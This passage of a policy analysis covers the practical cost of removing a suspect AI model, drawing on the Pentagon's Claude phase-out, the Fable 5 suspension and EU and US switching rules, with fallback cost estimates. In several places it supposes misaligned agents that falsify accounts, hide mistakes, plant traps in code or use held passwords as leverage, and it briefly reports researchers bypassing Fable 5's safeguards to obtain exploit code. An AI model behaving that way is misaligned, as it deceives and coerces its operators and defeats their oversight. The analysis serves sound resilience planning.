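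Early estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude ranged from minutes to 18 months. Scientific American estimated that the swap itself would take minutes, and a source close to Palantir, the defence contractor that hosted Claude on the classified networks, called it simple. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters in a report carried by Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Both estimates could be right, because installing a model is only a small part of getting it approved and into use. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

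Engineers also had to rework what they had built around Claude. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence and helps select targets for weapons, used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. One of Reuters' sources said that Palantir would have to replace Claude in Maven with another model and rebuild parts of the software. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon expected to lose agents they had created to sift through large amounts of data. Of these cases, the loss of those agents would be the most similar to losing Marram's fourteen months of notes, though nobody has published a description of what the agents had stored.

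In the meantime, some staff worked manually, using tools such as Microsoft Excel for some tasks they used to give Claude, including searching large datasets, an official told Reuters. In terms of the cost formula, they still had some output without AI, but the official gave no figure for how much slower the work became.

Some of the knowledge at risk was what users had learned, over months of working with Claude, about which requests it handled badly and which answers needed a second look. Lauren Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones, and so might trust the new model too much for a while. This problem would be worse for a company replacing a misaligned system, because its staff would need to be especially alert to faults in the new one.

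She also said that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and that it was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. Although some developers had built agents, the Pentagon probably relied on Claude less than Marram relies on the agents that run its payments every night. Losing Claude may therefore have disrupted the Pentagon less than losing a model would disrupt a company like Marram.

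### Users who delayed

Many of the people who had to carry out the order did not want to. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to a rival or make sure they could return to Claude quickly. One contractor called Claude "the best" and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

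According to Reuters' sources, the military was still using Claude to support operations in the conflict with Iran after officially labelling Anthropic a risk to national security. This looks like passive leverage. The Pentagon had decided that the product was unsafe to rely on but kept using it because stopping at once would have been too disruptive.

However, this case only partly resembles one in which a model is suspected of misalignment. The order allowed six months to remove Claude, and many of the people who delayed thought the reason for removing it was foolish or would soon disappear. They would have had far less reason to wait for a settlement if they had believed that Claude was falsifying intelligence.

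At Marram, too, the people who use a system every day may trust it more than the people who order its removal do, and they would largely control how fast the removal happens. If the evidence of misalignment were ambiguous or secret, they might not believe it, and might treat the order much as the Pentagon's staff treated theirs.

### How long the removal took

By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove every Anthropic product by 1 September, ahead of the Pentagon's deadline. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) describes the memo containing the order, which the news site Breaking Defense obtained.

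On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved. He said all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

The BBC's account in early October conflicts with this. It reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, but its sources said Claude had still been in Maven the week before. A Korean summary of the BBC's report, 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, adds that the Pentagon had meant to finish removing Claude by the end of August and was late because Claude was built into several systems.

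Both accounts could be accurate if Palantir had moved Maven's main functions months earlier while a few older workflows still called Claude. Otherwise one of them is wrong, and the public evidence doesn't show which. Michael had an interest in making the move look easy, and the BBC's sources were anonymous. The difference hardly matters in an ordinary change of supplier, but if the model were misaligned, the later date would be the important one, because a single forgotten workflow in a targeting system could still do harm. The remaining 10% would matter for the same reason, and it may well include the systems that were hardest to change. Michael's figure of 90% was a rough estimate, and he did not specify whether he was counting systems, users or tasks.

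Even going by the later date, the removal took about seven months, much less than the 12 to 18 months that Saunders had suggested for certification. Within hours of the designation, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks, and Vincent describes the migration as fast-tracked. This is good evidence that a large organisation can replace a deeply embedded model in well under a year if its leaders insist. But seven months is a long time to keep using a system that might be working against its users.

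### Disagreement over the cost

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Taken literally, his claim is hard to reconcile with the staff who went back to Excel and the developers who expected to lose their agents. He may have meant that no military operation failed, which could be true even if staff lost a great deal of time. Sankar was also promoting his own product, since he said in the same interview that being able to choose and switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth.

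Michael went further, saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. In March, a contractor had said nearly the opposite about Grok. The two accounts may reflect different users, but the rivals had also had six months to improve. An organisation that can wait may get a better replacement, but waiting is dangerous if the current model is suspected of being misaligned.

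Another official told Vincent that a job that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. The official blamed the difference on the limits of GenAI.mil, an unclassified service that did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much an AI system's usefulness depends on its tools than of how Claude compares with its replacements.

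### Several models instead of one

The Pentagon responded by adding other models rather than by using less AI. Michael said that, regardless of the dispute, it was a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model". He pointed out that the Pentagon could instead have been relying on a model that had fallen behind its rivals, and said that the main remedy was to have several models. By October, according to Sankar, the Pentagon was using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

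Meanwhile, general dependence on AI may have been growing. One official told Vincent that staff had to run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office. The official wanted them to learn a new skill, but the rule could also make them less practised at working without AI. So the Pentagon probably came to depend less on any one model and more on AI as a whole.

An application can lack a fallback even when the Pentagon has four suppliers. Sankar said the people who build applications on Palantir's software choose which models to use. If one team builds everything around Grok and another around ChatGPT, the Pentagon has replaced one large dependence with several smaller ones. Each would be easier to end than the dependence on Claude was, mainly because the other models already have permission to run. But each team would still have to test a second model on its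 own work, and procurement rules could require that testing.

The government's legal case was also about the vendor. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. To a commander, such a shutdown would look much like a misaligned system refusing to work. But the majority was concerned about restrictions that Anthropic had chosen and publicly defended, not about aims the model had acquired by accident.

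### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was only for trusted members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's models to find weaknesses in software.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By several accounts,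 this was the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips and other hardware (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026).

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded the shutdown with a program that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last answered just before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time. A minute later, the service returned an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic had taken about four hours and forty minutes to comply, and most customers had less warning than that.

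Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. The government lifted its controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored the model the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies had regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Some businesses, including banks, kept access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, throughout the suspension, according to OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order*.

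| Claude model | Access after the order of 12 June |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | None until 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | None until 26 June, then over 100 US organisations |
| Mythos Preview | Continued for some of the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing |
| Opus 4.8 and all others | Continued for everyone |

Buying Fable 5 through another company did not preserve access to it. When Anthropic announced the model's return, it said it still had to re-enable Fable 5 on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so even a customer with accounts at all three would have been unable to use the model through them.

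### What Fable 5's customers did

After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, new conversations in its own apps fell back to Opus 4.8 or another model the user had set as the default, but conversations already running on Fable 5 ended with an error, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. Developers whose software called Fable 5 directly also got errors until they switched it to another model.

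Some companies had prepared for the withdrawal. Cosmic, which sells software for managing web content, said that it automatically moved all its customers' agents to Opus 4.8 with no downtime. In *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, it also said that the agents would stay on Opus 4.8 unless customers switched them back. Cosmic had an interest in reporting a smooth change, and an agent can keep running while doing worse work.

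A writer at ServeTheHome, a site that reviews computer hardware, had been making good progress on a software project with Fable 5. The suspension stopped the project "in its tracks" because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at it. Cosmic said the same fallback was good enough for its agents, but their work was easier. A company that tests its fallback only on routine work could easily miss that it is inadequate for harder work.

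Fable 5 was also slightly different when it returned. Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the method that had alarmed the government. It blocked the method in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. When the classifier stopped a request, Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Customers who had waited for Fable 5 therefore still had to check whether it would do the same work.

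### A fallback with the same fault

Opus 4.8 was a convenient replacement because it came from the same maker and worked through the same interface, but it may also have had the fault that prompted the removal. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the test and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same weaknesses. All eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

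Anthropic argued from this that the order was unjustified. But if the demonstration was a good reason to remove Fable 5, its customers had been sent to a model that could produce it too. The government could reply that it feared what else the method might make possible, since the underlying model was much better at finding weaknesses than Opus 4.8. The two sides would disagree about which fault prompted the removal, and so about which models were acceptable substitutes. Marram's supervisors would have to settle the same question before choosing a replacement. If the fault is one false entry in the accounts, a rival that avoids it will do, but if the entry is a sign that the system hides its mistakes, they need to test any replacement for that.

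A customer might have looked to another maker for a substitute, but the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Older models from both companies remained available. Still, keeping an American rival as a fallback does not fully protect a company from a political decision in Washington, since the government restricted the newest models of two leading makers at about the same time.

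The case may also affect how willing AI companies are to report faults. A legal expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* asked why a developer would cooperate with government tests if a disputed result could lead to such a drastic response. Anthropic responded by promising the government earlier access to its models and faster reports of serious problems. But it made that promise while recovering from a shutdown, and other companies might prefer to say less. Customers would then have less evidence for deciding whether to remove a model.

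### Warning, fallback and loss

The Pentagon had much longer to prepare than Fable 5's customers, but it also had much more to replace.

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the order | More than a year | Three days |
| Warning | Six months | Less than five hours |
| Fallback at the time of the order | No approved model on the classified networks | Opus 4.8 |
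| Time without the model | Permanent | 19 days |
| Reported losses | Custom agents, rebuilt workflows, tasks done by hand | Interrupted conversations, less accurate work |

Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days when it was withdrawn, so they had built almost nothing around it, and most could return to what they had used the week before. Their experience does not show that organisations can cope with a sudden removal. At the Pentagon, Claude stayed in use while engineers prepared its replacements, so that case does not show that a long-established model is safe to remove.

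A suspicion of misalignment could require the immediate removal of a system that has been in use for over a year, which would combine the harder part of each case. If the Pentagon had had to remove Claude from its classified networks in one evening in March, it would have lost the only language model approved for those networks during a conflict with Iran. Until a second model was approved, its staff would have had to do by hand everything that some of them did in Excel.

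Marram would also have had more to remove than the Pentagon. The Pentagon could keep code that people had written with Claude Code, since nobody thought it was sabotaged. If Marram removed its system for being deceitful, it would have to check fourteen months of software the system had written, and any traps in that software would remain if a replacement system took it over. Neither case includes an estimate of how much work this would take.

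### Attachment to GPT-4o

People may also resist a removal because they are fond of the model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who had come to treat GPT-4o as a companion, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

OpenAI had a newer model ready and full control over the old one, but its users' feelings about the old model still delayed the removal. An estimate of engineering costs would not show this form of passive leverage, which could also arise at a company whose staff have grown used to one agent's manner.

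Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* advised AI companies to let users choose which model they use, or at least to tell them which one is answering. It argued that users had little reason to trust a company to choose for them, since the company might pick the cheapest model. That advice is sensible for an ordinary product change, but if OpenAI had been withdrawing GPT-4o because it suspected the model of manipulating people, letting users choose would have kept it running for those most attached to it.

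## Rules and designs meant to keep replacement possible

A company can do much of the work of replacing an AI model before it has any reason to remove one. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a design for this, prompted by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Wei and Shu worry that a supplier, even one that means no harm, can limit what an army does by updating its model, refusing certain requests or cutting off access. In their design, commercial models supply analysis and the state owns all the software that acts on it.

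### Control outside the model

Marram could use the same design. When a bank rejects a transfer, Marram's own software chooses a model and sends it the case. The model replies on a fixed form with the transfer number, a proposed repair and the evidence for it. The software checks the repair against company rules, such as a limit on the amount, and refers it to a supervisor for approval. A separate program that holds the bank passwords then sends the corrected file. Marram's software also logs which version of the model proposed the repair, so supervisors can trace the repair later.

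The fixed form makes switching easier because the programs that read it can stay the same when another model fills it in. Marram also wouldn't have to rebuild its rules in the new model's prompts. Keeping the passwords elsewhere limits active leverage, since an agent that cannot send a file by itself has less to threaten with. But Marram would still need some model to work out the repairs, so its dependence on AI in general would not change.

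Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that the networks of companies behind AI products lack this kind of modularity, and that an application built around one model's quirks may be costly to move. One reason may be that modularity limits what a model can do. For example, if forty transfers fail for the same reason, a strong model might notice, but it couldn't report the pattern on a form that has room for only one repair at a time. Wei and Shu ran no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how much performance a user would give up.

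The controlling software may itself become hard to replace, and the supervisors could not simply trust it if the suspect agents had written it.

Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. This is close to the particular removal test, but it is about suppliers rather than models, so a company could pass by buying the same model through a second cloud provider.

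### Rehearsing the switch

Designers should also decide in advance how a system will run when a model is unavailable. Wei and Shu accept that stopping completely may be safer than carrying on without checks, but they call a system brittle if nothing can take over from the model. Marram might have an ordinary program send routine transfers, give rejected transfers to a second model, and hold back anything the supervisors have no time to check. It would need to practise this with real payments, because an expired password or a missing bank approval can disable a fallback that works in a demonstration.

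In the handover Zhao and Zhao describe, the operator first stops the old agent from taking new work and raises a counter, so that the rest of the system rejects anything sent under the old number. The operator then saves the agent's state, checks that it is complete, connects the new model and loads the state. Work resumes only after a final check. In supervised trials, an agent moved from Codex to another system, Muse, and back again five times, and every move succeeded on the first attempt. When the researchers deliberately interrupted a task, the software rejected an outdated reply and recorded the task as finished only once.

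These trials assumed that the old agent would cooperate. Zhao and Zhao exclude the case of a malicious copy with its own working passwords, because remote services such as Slack do not check the counter. If Marram suspected its agents, it would have to cancel every password they might hold before relying on this procedure.

Zhao and Zhao also want a system to stop when its chosen provider lacks something the task needs, instead of silently switching to another. Automatic switching can keep work going, as it did for Cosmic's customers when Fable 5 disappeared, but it can also send the work to a model that nobody has tested for the fault.

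### Open weights

If Marram ran an open-weight model on its own machines, the maker could not withdraw that copy, change it overnight or retire it at three months' notice. The copy would also keep running if several hosted services failed on the same morning. A company that normally uses a better hosted model might therefore keep an open-weight one in reserve.

If the open model does the daily work, however, Marram still depends on that checkpoint, the particular saved version of the weights. Removing it would take as long as removing a hosted model that Marram had adapted to in the same way. The maker also cannot recall a faulty version from everyone who downloaded it.

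Having the weights does help with an investigation. Marram could take the model out of service and keep a copy for researchers to examine, or try to train the fault away. If the model were fully open, meaning its makers had also published its code and training data, researchers could also look for the source of the fault in the data.

### Exit plans under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial companies to plan how they would leave important technology suppliers. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms and many others, according to the European Union's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. It would cover Marram if the company held a European payments licence. The law has applied since 17 January 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022).

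Article 28, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires companies to have an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must account for the supplier's failure, among other risks. The company must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching regulatory requirements or harming the service its clients receive. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026) adds that a supplementary regulation requires a separate plan for each contract.

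DORA's definition of a technology service is broad enough to include a hosted AI model, since it covers digital and data services that users receive through computer systems on an ongoing basis. Article 28 doesn't mention agents' notes or learned procedures. But if Marram could not keep payments running without its agents' notes, a plan that left them out would not meet the requirement to avoid disruption.

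The article concerns suppliers, so a bank's exit plan could move it from one cloud to another and keep the same model. The plan could also be untested. The compliance firm Copla, quoted in RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms*, warns that most institutions think a right to terminate the contract is enough. Copla has a commercial interest in saying so, but it is right that termination rights are not enough, because a bank can end a contract without having anywhere else to move the work.

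A bank cannot tell whether two hundred others have named the same fallback, whose maker might be unable to serve them all at once. Authorities could find this bottleneck in advance if they collected the name of each bank's fallback along with the switching times that the Financial Stability Board proposed as an indicator. They would also need to know which models were built on the same base model or trained on the outputs of the same model. The Board itself cannot compel banks to do anything.

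### Switching rights under the Data Act

Unlike DORA, the Data Act places duties on the supplier rather than the customer. It applies to companies that provide cloud and similar data processing services to customers in the EU, wherever the provider is based. It doesn't mention language models, but it probably covers hosted agent services.

The European Union's Data Act limits how long a provider can delay a customer who wants to leave. A contract may require at most two months' notice, after which the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. If 30 days is technically impossible, the provider may take up to seven months but must explain why. It must keep the service running during the move, and the customer then has at least 30 days to retrieve data. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching, though they may still charge penalties for ending a contract early.

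These limits suit an ordinary change of supplier better than an urgent removal. Marram could stop sending work to a suspect agent immediately, but might wait three months for the provider to finish transferring the data. If the only copy of the agent's notes was on the provider's machines, that delay could keep a replacement from being ready in time.

The Act does not mention agent memory either. It lets customers export input and output data generated directly or indirectly by their use of the service, except for trade secrets and material protected by intellectual property rights. Notes about which bank rejects an accented letter probably qualify for export. The provider could more plausibly withhold a search index or specially trained weights. However, the Act's trade secret exemptions must not impede or delay the switch, so Marram could argue for access to these too, though it is unclear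 whether it would succeed.

A right to the files doesn't guarantee that another model can use them. The Act requires only providers of basic infrastructure, such as servers, to help customers reach "functional equivalence", meaning that the new service produces comparable results for the features both services share. Other providers must offer open interfaces and, where no common standard exists, export the data in a commonly used machine-readable format. Notes that an agent wrote in its own shorthand could meet that requirement and still be useless to its successor. The Act also exempts services built mainly for one customer from its ban on switching charges, so it gives less protection where dependence on one particular system is likely to be strongest.

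A proposed package that would amend the Data Act and other laws may change the switching rules. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, so the amendments are not yet law.

### Lock-in rules for US agencies

Memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), directs US federal agencies to include terms in AI contracts that keep the cost of changing vendors from becoming prohibitive. Such terms may require the vendor to transfer knowledge, make data and models portable, or give the agency rights to code and models produced under the contract. The memo applies to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after its publication on 3 April 2025, and to later renewals of older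 contracts. The OECD still listed it among current policy initiatives in May 2026.

The memo binds agencies, which must then apply its requirements to their vendors by contract. It excludes the intelligence agencies and AI that is part of a national security system. It therefore did not cover the Pentagon's classified networks, where Claude was the only approved language model.

Under the memo, an agency that decides not to renew a contract should settle its continuing access to data and "derived products", including whether they will be in a usable format. "Derived products" could include an agent's notes and learned procedures, but the memo mentions neither. A provision on testing may be more useful against misalignment. Agencies must run independent evaluations on data they have defined themselves. The data should resemble real use and be inaccessible to the vendor, which would prevent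 the vendor from training its model on the test questions.

The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, added its own contract clause, effective 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may suspend a language model at any time, whereas a June draft had tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. If the government ends an order because the contractor is at fault, the contractor pays decommissioning costs up to 25% of the order's value, and the agency would have to pay the rest. The clause makes it easier for the agency to order a model's removal, but leaves it to arrange a replacement.

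### The cost of spare capacity

Critics can object that preparing a fallback is not worth the effort when models improve every few months. A second model that Marram prepares in January may look weak by June, and Marram may never need it. If Marram does need a fallback, a newer model might do the work better with less preparation.

Suppose the second model handles 2% of Marram's transfers. In the earlier example its work is worth $1.8 million a week at full scale, compared with $2.0 million for the main system, so this share costs about $0.2 million a year in weaker results. If engineers spend another $0.3 million keeping it in order, the total is $0.5 million. The fallback's $14 million saving in the earlier ten-week switch is

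T(u₁ − u₀)

Here T is the length of the switch (10 weeks), u₁ is the weekly value of Marram's work with the fallback ($1.8 million), and u₀ is the value without it ($0.4 million). The sum doesn't depend on the quality of the main system, so improving that system doesn't make the fallback less valuable.

Suppose the human fallback is forty extra engineers at $200,000 each, who could keep Marram earning $1.6 million a week by doing the work by hand. The last column of the table shows how likely a removal must be in a given year for each fallback to pay for itself.

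| Fallback (costs and savings in millions of dollars) | Yearly cost | Average saving per removal | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model, ten-week switch | 0.5 | 14.0 | 4% |
| The same, but out of date (u₁ = 1.7) | 0.5 | 13.0 | 4% |
| The same, with a 44% chance of sharing the fault | 0.5 | 7.8 | 6% |
| Second model, two-week switch | 0.5 | 2.8 | 18% |
| Forty engineers, ten-week switch | 8.0 | 12.0 | 67% |

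In this example, an old fallback is nearly as good as a new one, because the main alternative is having no AI at all. The critics are right that refitting the fallback after every major release is wasteful. Marram would have to do this three times a year at $1 million each, and the chance of removal would need to be at least 21% to justify the engineering cost alone.

Their case is strongest if progress makes switching faster. If Marram could fit and approve a new model in two weeks, it might reasonably do without a standing fallback. But many replacements in VentureBeat's survey took more than a month, and the Pentagon's took about seven months. Much of the preparation also stays useful from one model to the next. The test cases, fixed forms and raw records that help Marram leave a bad model would also help it adopt a better one sooner, so part of the preparation would be worth doing even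 if nothing went wrong.

A second vendor reduces dependence on one particular AI system, but not dependence on AI agents in general. It could even increase general dependence if Marram felt safe enough to dismiss more of its staff. It also offers little protection against misalignment if both vendors' models are misaligned in the same way.

Human engineers reduce both forms of dependence, but Marram has to pay them every day. Forty engineers are hard to justify as insurance against a ten-week switch. They are worth much more if every available model has the fault. With them, a year without AI would cost Marram $20.8 million instead of $83.2 million, and they would pay for themselves if the yearly chance of this happening were above 13%. They could also check the agents' accounts in the meantime, which would offset some of their cost and might reveal a fault sooner.

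Marram's own calculations leave out losses to the shops it pays. A company that bears only part of the harm will tend to buy too little spare capacity. This is a good reason for regulators to require a tested way to switch to another system instead of leaving the choice to each company.
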